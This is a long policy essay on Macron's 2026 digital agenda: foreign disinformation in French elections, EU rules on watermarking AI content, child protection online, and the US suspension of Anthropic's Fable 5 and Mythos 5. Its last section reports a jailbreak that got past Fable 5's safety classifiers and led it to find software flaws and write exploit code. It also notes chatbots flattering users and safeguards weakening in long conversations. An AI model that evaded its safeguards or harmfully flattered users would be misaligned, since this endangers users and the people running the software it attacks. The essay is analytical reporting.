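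Fact-checkers are seeing more AI-generated disinformation. In its brief on December 2025, the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO, 2026) reported a new record and said that organised campaigns, including Russian war propaganda, increasingly relied on such material because it was quick and cheap to make. The record shows that supply is growing, but fact-checkers pick out what looks false and important, so their totals are a poor guide to what an ordinary person sees in a day.

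### Fake accounts and websites in the local elections

France is better informed than most countries about organised deception because it has Viginum, a government service created in 2021 to detect foreign digital interference. It looks for foreign actors who deliberately spread false or misleading content on a large scale by artificial or automated means. Viginum published its report on the local elections of 15 and 22 March 2026 on 11 June, six days before Macron spoke at Évian.

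Viginum found four foreign operations. Its deputy head, Anne-Sophie Dhiver, described them in an interview with Pédech (2026), in *Ingérences numériques étrangères*:

- Storm-1516, a pro-Russian operation, imitated the campaign website of Pierre-Yves Bournazel, a candidate for mayor of Paris, and misrepresented his programme.
- Matriochka, also pro-Russian, put out fake news reports under the names of BFM TV, RTL, *Le Monde*, NewsGuard and Euronews.
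- Hydras Danbau, which Viginum had not seen before, used more than 100 Facebook pages and 73 French-language websites to spread divisive content, some of it about candidates.
- Rokh Solis, also new, used websites and fake accounts to discredit the left-wing party La France Insoumise and several of its candidates. Viginum traced it to Israel but could not establish who had ordered it.

Of the four operations, Rokh Solis best matches the fear that automated accounts will imitate public opinion. Its operators worked on several platforms and tried many times to boost their own posts artificially, but Viginum found in its technical report that the operation had little visibility online before the vote. Dhiver said much the same of all four, which failed to spread beyond their own networks of sites and accounts. Viginum judged that they were not of a kind that could have distorted the information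 citizens received.

Dhiver did not mention AI in describing any of the operations. Copied websites and fake accounts are older than today's chatbots, so not every case of foreign interference counts as a harm done by AI. AI can make such operations cheaper because people no longer have to write the fake accounts' posts, and Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that covert campaigns already use it to hold conversations with members of the public. But the operators in March already had plenty of content, and writing posts faster would not have solved their lack of readers.

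Viginum's verdict also has limits. Viginum can assess only the operations it detects, and the most convincing imitations of public opinion would be the hardest to detect. Its remit excludes deception by French parties and open campaigning by foreign politicians. Dhiver also attributed the limited impact partly to Viginum and the other public bodies protecting the election, which had warned the public and passed technical details to the platforms. Those measures may have helped, but the operations might also have failed without them.

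### The presidential campaign

The presidential election of April 2027 is a more attractive target than the local elections. Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu warned of "heavy" threats of interference in the presidential vote when he presented the findings on those local elections (CNEWS, *Des «menaces lourdes» sur la présidentielle*, 2026). Viginum also expects the risk to grow.

The number of foreign interference attempts seems to have risen. The interior minister, Laurent Nuñez, said on 20 October that about a hundred foreign digital operations had targeted the presidential election since the summer (David, 2026, *La présidentielle déjà ciblée par « une centaine d’opérations » numériques d’ingérences étrangères*). Haut-commissariat à la stratégie et au plan's *Contre les ingérences, pour un nouveau bouclier démocratique, français et européen !* (2026) reports 174 foreign cases that Viginum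 documented between 2021 and the spring of 2026. A hundred in a few months would be a very large increase, unless Nuñez was counting smaller incidents than Viginum does. The number of attempts is also a poor measure of how many voters they reached.

In August, pro-Russian operators spread fakes about the politicians Édouard Philippe, Raphaël Glucksmann and Gabriel Attal. The French media covered the campaign widely, but RTL's *Ingérences russes* (2026) found that very few internet users had seen the fakes directly. Many more people must have learnt of them from the news.

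The sceptics' main argument is that a fake has to reach voters, hold their attention and convince them, and the new belief then has to last until polling day and outweigh everything else they know about the candidates. Failure at any of these steps is enough to make the effect negligible. The French operations mostly failed to find an audience. The coup video found one, but there is no good evidence about what its viewers believed. The chatbots convinced people in experiments, but the experiments supplied the audience, and most of the effect wore off.

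The sceptics' case is strong on what has happened in France so far but weaker as a forecast. A single fake that spread like the coup video on the eve of a close vote could change the result even if its effect on voters did not last.

### Loss of trust

According to Dhiver, the pro-Russian operations in March were meant to get talked about, unsettle public debate and make it harder to tell true from false, rather than to convince people of their stories. Low viewing figures are less reassuring if that was the aim. By that standard the August fakes may have done rather well, because journalists and officials gave them publicity they had not attracted on their own.

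This puts the French authorities in an awkward position. Dhiver counts public denunciation among the measures that limited the operations in March, but each denunciation also reminds people that what they see may be fake. Staying silent draws criticism too. François Piquemal, an MP from La France Insoumise, asked Nuñez in parliament whether he wished to add a state secret to foreign interference, and when the government would publish the report on it, according to the record of the Assemblée nationale.

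Distrust can also help the dishonest. A politician caught out by a genuine recording can dismiss it as AI-made, and the excuse becomes more believable as fakes become more common. This effect is plausible but hard to measure. In a poll in Verian's *Observatoire des municipales* before the local elections, 47% of French people said they were worried about foreign attempts to influence the vote, and 43% thought such attempts likely. Their worry was not unreasonable given what Viginum later reported, but the poll does not show that people trust genuine news any less than before, or that AI is the reason.

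### What would settle the question

The most useful missing information is about exposure. Platforms know how many different people saw a fake, where they lived and how long they watched, but researchers mostly do not. European law already provides for researchers' access to platform data, and Arcom, the French media regulator, called in its *Rapport sur la campagne des élections municipales 2026* for that access to work in practice. If the data showed that fakes mainly reach small groups who already agree with them, the sceptics would have the stronger case. It would be much more worrying if undecided voters regularly saw them.

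Researchers would then need to find out what exposure does. They could offer some voters access to a political chatbot during a real campaign, without paying them to use it, and compare their opinions and turnout with those of voters who weren't offered it. To measure changes in trust, they would have to show the same people genuine and fabricated reports over several years. Growing doubt about both kinds of report would support Macron's concern, but if people grew more doubtful only of the fabricated ones, that would mean the public was learning to tell them apart.

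## Marking AI-generated content

When Macron promised on 17 June to push for the marking of AI content at European level, the European Union already had a law that required it. The AI Act had been in force since August 2024, and its marking duties were due to start in August 2026. The European Commission had also published a detailed code of practice on 10 June, according to its *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026). How much marking helps will depend on how the marks work, how easily they can be removed and who has to attach them.

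### Labels, signatures and watermarks

The simplest mark is a visible label. The European *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026), drafted by six independent experts, describes a label whose main element is the capital letters "AI", placed so that people notice them without clicking. The label should stay on screen long enough to be noticed, while an audio recording should open with a short spoken disclaimer instead. Where a national language law rules out English, the letters may follow the local language, so French viewers might see "IA". Such a label is easy to understand, but it is also easy to crop out of a picture.

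Signed provenance data is a record stored inside the file, where viewers don't normally see it. The generator notes that AI made the content, and perhaps which tool made it and when. Software then reduces the content and the record to a hash, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters either. The company signs the hash with a secret key, and anyone can use the matching public key to check that the signature is genuine and that nobody has changed the file since.

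The code requires a signature of this kind but doesn't name a standard. IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news media, concluded that only one existing technology, C2PA, meets the description. C2PA is an open standard that technology and media companies developed together. Its signatures are very hard to forge, but a screenshot is enough to lose them because it creates a new file without the record. Someone who checks the screenshot will find neither the picture's history nor any sign of tampering.

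A watermark is harder to lose because it is part of the content. The generator makes changes to the pixels, sound or choice of words that are too small for people to notice but regular enough for a detector to find. A screenshot usually keeps much of this pattern because it copies the pixels. Google's version is called SynthID. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026) lists OpenAI, Apple and NVIDIA among the companies Google has worked with on transparency.

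Bontcheva and her colleagues accept that none of these techniques is enough alone. Companies that sign the code must use both signed data and a watermark for images, audio, video and documents such as PDFs. Plain text, such as a reply in a chat window, has nowhere to store signed data, so it gets only the watermark.

### How a text watermark works

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, a generator can use a secret key to sort its vocabulary into a "green" half and a "red" half, with a new sorting each time, and make the green tokens slightly more likely. Readers notice nothing, since there is usually more than one good way to continue a sentence. Someone with the key can check for the mark by repeating the sorting and counting the green tokens.

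Suppose that a text has 200 words and that each word is one token. A writer who doesn't know the key will use about 100 green words by chance. The count varies from text to text, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 7.1. If the detector finds 130 green words, the result is

z = (130 − 100) / 7.1 = 4.2

which means that the count is 4.2 standard deviations above what chance would give. Fewer than one unmarked text in 50,000 would score that high, so this is strong evidence that the text carries the watermark.

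If someone rewrites the text heavily and only 108 green words remain, the score falls to z = (108 − 100) / 7.1 = 1.1. About one unmarked text in seven would score at least as high, so the score no longer shows that a machine wrote the original.

Length affects detection as much as editing does. In the first text, 65% of the words were green. A 50-word post with the same share would score only 2.1, and a platform that treated that score as proof would wrongly flag well over 10,000 of every million human posts it checked. The code therefore exempts text shorter than 200 tokens, or roughly 150 English words. Bontcheva and her colleagues expect the threshold to fall as methods improve, but for now the exemption probably covers most of what fake accounts post.

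Even for text above the threshold, companies may restrict their detectors to verified experts, such as journalists and researchers, because the results can be misleading. A voter who suspects that a long post is AI-generated may therefore have no way to check it.

### Who has to mark what

Article 50 of the AI Act divides the work between two groups. Providers develop AI systems and put them on the market under their own name. Deployers use those systems professionally, as an advertising agency or a newspaper might. The duties that bear on Macron's proposal are these:

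| Who | Duty | Main exception |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a chatbot | Make sure people know they are dealing with AI | When it is obvious |
| Provider of a generator of text, images, audio or video | Put machine-readable marks in the output and make it detectable as AI-made | Standard editing, such as spelling correction |
| Deployer who makes a deepfake | Disclose that AI made or altered it | A lighter duty for evident art, satire or fiction |
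| Deployer who publishes AI text on a matter of public interest | Disclose that AI made or altered it | When a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility |

A deepfake, for this purpose, is an AI-generated or AI-altered image, audio recording or video that resembles real people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. The deployer must disclose that the content is AI-generated or altered by the time people first see or hear it, and cannot rely on the provider's invisible mark as the disclosure.

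Naming an editor isn't enough to qualify for the exception for edited text. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the reviewer must examine the substance of the text, and a spell-check doesn't count. The exception is still potentially large, because the owner of a propaganda website could name an editor who hasn't done this, and an authority would have to find out what the editor of an anonymous website actually did.

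The law doesn't apply to private individuals. The Commission explains on the same page that a person who makes a deepfake for personal reasons and spreads it on social media doesn't have to label it. The exemption ends when someone regularly earns money from the activity.

If the 17-year-old in Burkina Faso had posted his video of a fabricated coup in Paris in December 2026 instead of December 2025, the company behind the generator would have had to mark the file, at least if it offered the tool in Europe. The teenager would have had to label the video only if he counted as a deployer, which he would not have unless such videos were a regular source of income. Living in Africa would not have exempted him, because the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) cover foreign deployers who post deepfakes on the open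 internet.

Facebook would have had no duty under Article 50 either. The guidelines treat a platform that only spreads other people's content as neither provider nor deployer, but "strongly encourage" it to preserve the marks. So the video could have spread just as far with no visible label, and nobody would have broken the marking rules. A separate European law, the Digital Services Act, does require the largest platforms to reduce risks to society, but it gives them more choice about how.

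### The timetable and the fines

In the summer of 2026, European governments and the European Parliament postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk AI, such as systems used in hiring, to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. The delay for marking was much shorter. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gave companies whose generators were on the market before 2 August until 2 December to start marking their output. New generators had to comply from 2 August, as did everyone with a duty to label deepfakes or public-interest text, though no one has to label content they made before August.

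As of the end of the first week of December, the marking duty has applied to the most widely used generators for only a few days, so it is too early to say how well companies are complying.

The fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion would risk €300 million. National authorities do most of the enforcement. The AI Office, a part of the Commission, supervises companies that built both the AI system and the general-purpose model it runs on, as well as AI built into the largest platforms and search engines. Its officials can inspect a company's premises in the Union and, if the company refuses to cooperate, add daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover.

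### The code and who signed it

The code is voluntary. Drafting began in September 2025 and involved more than 187 participants from companies, universities, campaign groups and governments, according to the European Commission's question-and-answer page, *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. Signing doesn't prove that a company obeys the law, but regulators will concentrate on whether signatories keep to the code. A company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the law, and can expect more requests for information.

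According to the European Commission's list (2026), 266 organisations had signed by 18 November. They included eight of the twelve companies at the Évian lunch: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral, Cohere, Synthesia and Black Forest Labs. The other four, Salesforce, Domyn, Sakana AI and Sarvam AI, had not signed. Nor had Midjourney, a popular image generator, or Elon Musk's AI company, which makes the chatbot Grok. Article 50 binds any of these companies that offer generators in Europe, whether or not they sign.

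A separate section of the code covers the labelling of deepfakes and published text. That section had 219 signatories, including the European Court of Auditors and several Greek and Lithuanian news sites, but none of France's national newspapers, broadcasters or political parties. The newspapers have a good reason not to sign, since text that an editor has checked needs no label. It would be reassuring if the parties signed, since they will be making videos and posters for a presidential campaign in a few months.

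The code's main weakness is that it sets no minimum share of marks that must survive testing. Companies must make their marks robust against compression, cropping, screenshots, paraphrasing, translation into another language and back, and filming a screen with a camera. They must also test against deliberate attacks, but each company decides which attacks are plausible enough to test. Until recognised benchmarks exist, each company may also use its own. Regulators can review the results, but they will have trouble comparing figures from different companies.

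### What changed after Évian

Macron did not say what his push at European level would add to Article 50. The first European decision after his statement instead allowed a short delay. On 29 June, twelve days later, the Council of the EU, where France and the other national governments vote, approved the amendments that gave existing generators four more months to comply.

The Commission followed with its guidelines on 20 July, and the duties began on 2 August. Both came from the 2024 law, and most of the work on the code was done before the leaders met at Évian, so it would be wrong to credit Macron with any of this. The Commission's announcements of the code and the guidelines don't mention a French proposal, but that is weak evidence because such notices rarely single out one government.

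A French proposal could have required platforms to preserve marks and show them to users, which would have closed the largest gap in the law. France can also do much on its own, because national authorities enforce most of Article 50. If French officials regularly tested the generators on sale in France and published the results, they would give companies a stronger reason to take marking seriously than another declaration would.

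### Whether the marks reach the viewer

A mark that survives editing can still be lost when someone uploads the file to a platform. Platforms routinely compress and convert uploads, which can unintentionally remove signed data. Meta has signed the part of the code for providers, so it has promised that its AI systems will not deliberately strip existing marks from pictures they are asked to alter. But the code only encourages keeping the marks on pictures that people post to Facebook or Instagram.

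Measuring the problem would not be difficult. A researcher could post a marked video on each platform, check whether viewers see a label, then download the video and check whether the signature and watermark survive. The test would need repeating regularly, because platforms can change how they handle files at any time. The results would also be a better guide to what voters see than a company's laboratory tests, which do not cover what happens after a file leaves the generator.

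According to IPTC, fact-checkers currently have to upload a suspicious image by hand to each AI company's detector, because no detector recognises every company's watermark. Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to fix this by agreeing on a common way of sending queries, building a shared detector, or putting a public "signpost" in each file that points to the right detector. The deadline is about two months before the French presidential election, which leaves little time to fix any problems.

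News organisations, fact-checkers and independent researchers get unlimited free use of the detectors. Companies may not keep a copy of what these users upload, which should reassure a journalist who wants to check a leaked recording. Users can also download a signed certificate of the result, so a fact-checker can show readers that the finding is real.

### What a label does to belief

Bontcheva and her colleagues write that a label is meant to tell people where content came from, not whether it is trustworthy. An accurate news report may need a label because it includes an AI-generated reconstruction of an accident, while a false article written by a person does not need one. If readers take "AI" to mean "false", they will doubt the accurate report and get no warning about the false article.

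Missing labels can mislead too. If a voter sees 1,000 videos during a campaign, 100 of them fabricated by AI, and labels reach 60 of the fakes, then 40 of the 940 unlabelled videos are fake. That is about 4%, compared with 10% when nothing had a label, so the voter is right to trust an unlabelled video a little more. But the 40 will include most of the fakes made to deceive, and a voter who treats a missing label as proof that a video is real will be easier to fool with those than before.

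Someone could also put an AI mark on a genuine recording to discredit it. Under the code, companies should guard against this by testing whether outsiders can copy their marks or misrepresent where content came from. The danger is greatest just before a vote, when a false "AI" result on an authentic but embarrassing video might need to be believed for only a day.

It is therefore important to test the labels on real readers, with true content as well as false. A good experiment would show people the same items with and without a label and measure how much they believe each one, including the unlabelled items that appear alongside. The code does not require companies to do this. Under the code, they "may" study whether people understand a detector's results, which is a much narrower question.

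### Those who will not mark

The main objection to marking is that hostile actors will not do it. The people behind Storm-1516, who copied a Paris candidate's website, will not add an "AI" icon to their videos. They can also use an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, and switch off any built-in watermarking. For open-source models, the code asks providers only to tell users in the documentation not to remove or alter the marks.

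The objection is decisive against visible labels, which depend on the person who publishes the content, but weaker against machine-readable marks, which the company that makes the generator adds whatever the user intends. Many people who make fakes are amateurs or in a hurry and will use the easiest commercial tool, so a fact-checker may find the watermark within minutes. A well-funded foreign service will avoid this problem, but doing so will take some effort.

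Supporters of marking would also use it on genuine content, since a broadcaster can sign its reports in the same way that an AI company signs synthetic ones. If every real BFM TV report carried a signature that phones and platforms checked automatically, counterfeits like those of the Matriochka operation would stand out for lacking one. A politician would also find it harder to dismiss a genuine interview as AI-made if the broadcaster could produce the signed original.

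This is probably the best long-term case for marking, but Article 50 does little to advance it, since it requires marks on AI content and not on authentic recordings. Signing authentic recordings would work only if most honest publishers did it and most platforms kept the signatures. Even then, a signature shows who published a recording and that nobody has altered it since, but not that it is true. The more people rely on signatures, the harder it will be for a bystander who films something important on an old phone to convince anyone that it happened.

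## Protecting children online

Child protection was the only part of Macron's digital agenda to get its own G7 declaration. The G7 leaders' call of 17 June covers everyone under 18, and its demands apply mainly to "digital service providers", a term broad enough to include social networks, video sites and chatbots. It does not mention social media by name, and it sets no minimum age for any service.

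### What the declaration asks for

Most of the text concerns online platforms in general. The leaders want services to be safe by design, meaning that companies consider the risks to children while building a product instead of waiting for complaints. They also want protective default settings, so that a 13-year-old's account might be private unless someone changed it, and parental controls that are easy to use. They are concerned about features that maximise attention and can lead to compulsive use.

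They say chatbots offer "important opportunities" for education and innovation, but recognise that these tools can undermine children's well-being and safety. They want providers to build in safety settings for minors, including parental controls and age assurance (any method of establishing or estimating a user's age).

The wording varies a good deal from one subject to another:

| Subject | Mainly about | Wording |
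|---|---|---|
| Safe design and default settings | All platforms | Companies have an "important role and opportunity" |
| Recommendation systems | Social media and video sites | They "should" favour material suited to the user's age |
| Age assurance | All platforms | The leaders "call on" companies to develop and apply it |
| Safety settings for chatbots | AI | "It is important" for companies to provide them |
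| Telling real content from synthetic | AI | The leaders "support ongoing efforts" by industry |
| Child sexual abuse material and intimate deepfakes | AI and all platforms | The leaders "remain strongly committed" to prohibiting them; companies "must" detect and remove them |
| Recruitment by extremists and criminals | All platforms | Companies "should" adopt safeguards |

The leaders use the word "must" for companies only in the passage on child sexual abuse material, a subject on which their governments already agreed. That passage covers generating the material as well as distributing it, so it applies to the makers of image generators. The leaders call the prohibition a "non-negotiable principle" in developing AI. They use much softer language on chatbots, where companies would have to change products that millions of teenagers use.

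The declaration leaves age assurance to each country's laws and circumstances, so a company could do everything the leaders ask and still face different age limits in Canada, the UK and France. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, describe the declaration as a move from isolated national rules towards a harmonised framework, which overstates what the text does.

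The leaders asked their ministers to meet regularly and to assess progress by the end of 2026.

### Why the governments could agree

At an AI summit in New Delhi earlier in the year, after an outcry over Grok, Macron had promised to protect children from "digital abuse" during the G7 presidency, according to the Irish Examiner's *Macron defends EU AI rules and vows crackdown on child ‘digital abuse’*. The subject was a shrewd choice because American technology companies, which oppose AI regulation and have the Trump administration's support, rarely argue in public against protecting children. Leanda Barrington-Leach, who runs the children's digital rights group 5Rights, said in AFP's *Campaigners urge G7 chiefs to protect children from AI risks* (2026) that opposing it "looks very bad for them". She thought child protection was the only area where the United States would sign a text calling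 for oversight and rules.

Protecting children also required less of governments than an agreement on frontier models. Such an agreement would oblige the United States to decide which foreigners could use its most valuable technology, whereas a country can protect its own children without giving anything to its neighbours. The declaration also defers to national law, so no leader had to change a law to support it.

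Macron's reasons for calling child protection a democratic value are less obvious, since the declaration doesn't mention democracy. One possible link is that children will vote in a few years and are forming their habits of reading and arguing now. The G7's digital ministers had listed news manipulation among the risks generative AI poses to minors, and the leaders want schools and parents to teach children to think critically about media. If teenagers learn about politics from a feed designed to hold their attention, or from a chatbot that agrees with everything they say, public debate may suffer later.

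That argument is reasonable, but it does not explain who signed. Egypt supported the declaration, and in November the United Arab Emirates, a federation of hereditary monarchies, joined a French declaration on AI and children, as The National's *UAE joins French AI safety declaration to protect children* (2026) reported. Governments of all kinds want to protect children, so the cause is useful for building a coalition but a rather poor way to show what democracies have in common.

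Support also fell somewhat when France asked for more than a statement. In July, France, Spain and Kenya launched a coalition on children's rights and AI alongside a United Nations meeting in Geneva. France Diplomatie's *Launch of the Coalition for Children's Rights and Protection* (2026) lists 18 founding states, including four G7 members (Canada, France, Italy and Japan) and three of the Évian partners (Brazil, Kenya and South Korea). The United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, India and Egypt had all supported the minors declaration three weeks earlier but were not founding members. The coalition later grew, and by 22 September Australia had become a co-chair and 26 states and eight UN bodies backed its roadmap, according to the Élysée's *Lancement de la feuille de route de la coalition pour les droits* (2026).

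### Age limits for social media

National governments have gone much further than the G7. When the leaders met in June, Australia and Indonesia had restricted children's access to social media, Canada and Britain were banning it for under-16s, and AFP thought France and Austria were likely to be next. France was behind some of the countries Macron praised at Évian.

Rules on children's use of AI were much rarer. AFP's main example was California, which moved to restrict chatbots after several teenagers killed themselves. Clara Chappaz, France's ambassador for digital affairs and AI, said governments could not "wait 15 years again", as they had with social media, before taking the right decision.

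Enforcing an age limit requires a way to check age. A service can ask for an identity document, estimate age from a photograph of the user's face, or infer it from how someone uses an account. It can also rely on an outside checker, which examines a document once and gives the user a digital token that proves only that they are over 16. The social network accepts the token without learning the user's name, and in a well-designed system the checker doesn't learn which network the user wants to join.

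Privacy is a serious objection to age checks because a platform cannot identify children without checking adults too. Some adults discuss politics under a pseudonym for good reasons, such as fear of an employer or a foreign government, and may leave a platform rather than show it a passport. A stolen database linking real names to accounts would also be very useful to the foreign services that Macron wants to keep out of French elections. A badly designed age check could therefore damage the democratic debate it was meant to protect. Tokens answer most of this objection if people trust whoever checks their age, and the G7 leaders asked for methods that preserve privacy.

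Software that estimates age from a face avoids documents but makes mistakes. If a country had 40 million adult users and 3 million users under 16, and the software misclassified 5% of each group, it would turn away 2 million adults and let in 150,000 children. The adults could appeal by showing a document, but that would bring back the privacy problem. Making the software stricter would keep out more children but also turn away more adults.

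Mistakes about a user's age matter less for chatbots, at least under the approach in the G7 declaration. A chatbot that wrongly takes an adult for a 15-year-old can switch to more cautious settings. This will annoy the adult, but they can still use the service while proving their age.

Children can also get around the checks, as Meloni warned after the summit. They can borrow an older brother's account, use a parent's document or connect through a country with no age limit. Supporters of bans can fairly reply that a law may work without stopping everyone. Teenagers use a social network largely because their friends do, so if most of a class leaves, the rest have less reason to stay.

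This reply is less convincing for chatbots, because a lonely 14-year-old who gets around the age check has the same companion whether or not any classmates use it. Making AI products safer is therefore probably more useful than keeping children away from them, and would also protect children who get past the checks.

Critics also say there is little evidence that bans improve children's lives. The Canadian and British bans were too new in June to provide evidence either way. Chappaz's argument about the 15 lost years supports acting before the evidence is in. It is stronger for measures that are easy to reverse, such as default settings, than for excluding a whole age group from places where some of them find friends or help.

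The companies prefer education to bans. "You can't do literacy by banning books," OpenAI's Chris Lehane said at a company event in Paris shortly before the summit. He has a point, since a teenager who first uses a chatbot at 16 will have had no practice in doubting it. But chatbots, unlike books, can adapt to keep people using them, and OpenAI has an obvious interest in teenage users. Lessons in using AI are also compatible with rules on how companies design it, and the G7 leaders asked for both.

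### Macron's call for a ban and the November charter

Macron took a harder line in the autumn, telling the newspaper *Les Echos* on 9 November that governments should ban any uses of AI that put children at risk. He mentioned children's mental health and their brains, and said that AI did not have to be the "Wild West", as Journal du Net's *Emmanuel Macron appelle à interdire l'IA présentant un risque pour les enfants* (2026) reported. He also spoke of watching AI's effect on "democratic and national security", presenting child protection and democracy together as he had at Évian.

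Macron did not propose banning AI for children altogether. But "risk" is a very low threshold for a ban, because any tool that gives advice will sometimes give bad advice. A workable ban would have to specify both a use, such as companion chatbots that simulate romance with minors, and how much harm is too much.

The next day, Macron attended a Child Summit at the Paris Peace Forum, an annual conference on international cooperation, where companies made commitments on AI and children in a charter. That morning, Loupia (2026) had named OpenAI and Anthropic in *Chatbots, jouets connectés* as companies due to commit. The forum also launched its *Children First Declaration* (Paris Peace Forum, 2026), a separate, broader text on children's rights that covers infant deaths, hunger and war as well as the internet. The Paris Call, on AI safety more generally, had come out the day before.

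The Élysée's *Charte d’engagement pour une intelligence artificielle plus sûre pour les enfants* (2026) contains a preamble, common principles, a commitment to independent research, and two annexes, one on organising the research programme and the other on evaluation methods and the communication of results. Much of the charter is about research, which is sensible given how little anyone knows about the long-term effects of chatbots on children.

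How AI models should be tested before children use them is disputed. Le Courrier de France's *Enfants et IA* (2026) reports that Macron said on 9 November that the companies would accept the principle of "pre-audit" and "pre-certification" before their models reached children. According to the news site, the charter does not contain the word "certification", and the companies do the testing themselves, "when relevant". AI writes all of the site's articles, so its account deserves some caution. But the Élysée's *9ème édition du Forum de Paris sur la Paix* (2026) also mentions only commitments to have tools "tested and evaluated" beforehand, not certification.

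Under certification, a company cannot offer a product to children until an outside body approves it, whereas a company that tests its own product can judge a problem acceptable and release the product anyway. Save the Children and its allies had asked governments for certification before sale and for meaningful penalties.

The Élysée's summary also refers to AI tools "intended for children". That phrase would clearly cover a talking toy or a homework tutor, but ChatGPT is a general product that many teenagers use. If companies read the commitment narrowly, it will not cover the chatbots that most worry parents.

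### How good the evidence of harm is

An expert committee gave Macron its report on children and AI on the day of the charter. According to Le Courrier de France, the report discusses two American boys, aged 14 and 16, who killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots made by Character.AI and OpenAI respectively. No court has ruled on whether the chatbots were to blame. Character.AI and Google settled the first boy's case and several others in January 2026 without establishing liability, and OpenAI contests the second boy's case. But OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations, and Character.AI later announced that it would end open-ended chats for under-18s.

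Such cases show that serious harm is possible, but not how common it is. Surveys give some idea of how many children are exposed. A quarter of 12- to 17-year-olds use generative AI every day, according to the report, and nearly half of young people in France discuss personal matters with it. In an American survey cited by AFP, more than 13% of people aged 12 to 21 used it for mental health advice. Some of them may have had nobody else to ask, and the French experts note benefits for isolated people and disabled pupils.

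Chatbots may also do damage by flattering their users. The report cites a study in which eleven models agreed with users far more often than other people did, even about harmful acts. Users wanted to return to the chatbots that agreed with them, so a company that trains its model to be less flattering may lose customers. Tanner and colleagues write that the UN's scientific panel on AI documented links between flattering chatbots and severe mental health harms in its first report.

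Some of the most alarming French figures rest on much weaker evidence. The Élysée said that chatbot use could reduce cognitive faculties by about 55%. Le Courrier de France traced the number to a study of 54 adults in Boston who wrote essays for 20 minutes while electrodes recorded their brain activity. The 55% was the largest difference between two groups in how information moved between areas of the brain. It did not measure a loss of ability, and the researchers reject the word "damage".

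The report also says that 10.6% of French pupils are dependent on AI, but that is about eleven of the 107 young people surveyed. Even if they had been a random sample, the true share could easily be anywhere from 5% to 16%. Another figure, that 92% of adolescents spend too much time on AI tools, comes from a poll of 764 young users and counts anyone who overuses at least one of four kinds of tool. The share was 45% for ChatGPT and similar chatbots.

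One campaign group estimated that Grok produced 3 million sexualised images in eleven days, including 23,000 of children. Even if the true numbers were a tenth of that, about 2,300 images of children would be enough to justify action, because their harm is clear without a long-term study. French prosecutors are investigating the images. This is also the subject on which the G7 leaders wrote "must", and governments can enforce that demand with criminal law while researchers study how chatbots affect children's minds.

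## Access to American frontier models

A government can protect children from chatbots with its own laws, but most have no frontier model of their own and depend on a few American companies for access. In June 2026 the US government showed how quickly it could cut off that access.

### The June directive

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, eight days before the lunch at Évian. Both run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests that look dangerous. Blocked questions about cybersecurity or biology went to an older model. Mythos 5 had fewer of these safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to organisations in Project Glasswing, its invitation-only cyberdefence programme. *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports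 that about 200 firms, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, were using Mythos through the programme in early June.

Fable 5 had been available to the public for three days when Anthropic received an order, at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, to stop all foreign nationals from using either model. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and the company's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

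The Commerce Department issued the order, as an American official confirmed in Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The department used export controls, which let it restrict the supply of sensitive goods and technology to foreigners. These controls can apply within the United States, because letting a foreign engineer in California use a controlled technology can count as an export. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, called this the first known use of such powers against a particular frontier model. It also warned companies to look for less obvious uses of the models, such as sales software that automatically sends requests to the newest Claude model.

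The letter cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained that the government had learnt of a report by Amazon researchers. They had found a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards, and Fable 5 had then identified several software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) reports that the administration feared hostile actors could do the same.

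Anthropic obeyed but thought the order was a misunderstanding. It said the jailbreak was narrow and that nobody had found a universal one, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities. When it repeated the work in the Amazon report, several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and China's Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could write the same demonstration code. Anthropic argued that if a finding like this justified a recall, no company could release a new frontier model.

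Anthropic also objected to the procedure. It agrees that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but it wants a process set out in law that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. In this case it had received only verbal evidence.

Anthropic was defending its best product, so its tests deserve some caution. It says researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, agreed that its safeguards were extremely strong. That would be important support from the department that issued the order, but the claim comes from Anthropic's account of the talks.

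There were also reasons to suspect a political motive. The National reported that Trump had called Anthropic "radical left" and "woke" on social media. The Defense Department had declared the company a supply-chain risk in March after a dispute over military uses of its models. Amodei had resisted a request to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. But two weeks after the directive, the administration got OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to customers the government had approved. Politics may have made the treatment of Anthropic harsher, but the concern about cyberattacks was evidently not just a pretext.

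### Macron's objection

Macron shared the American concern about security. He said officials in Washington feared that others could use the models "to attack them or attack us", in the translation published by Arab News. The word "us" matters to his argument because French and American banks run much of the same software and send each other money all day. A flaw that a French bank cannot find therefore also endangers its American partners. For this reason, Macron considered the "strictly nationalist" response a mistake even on security grounds.

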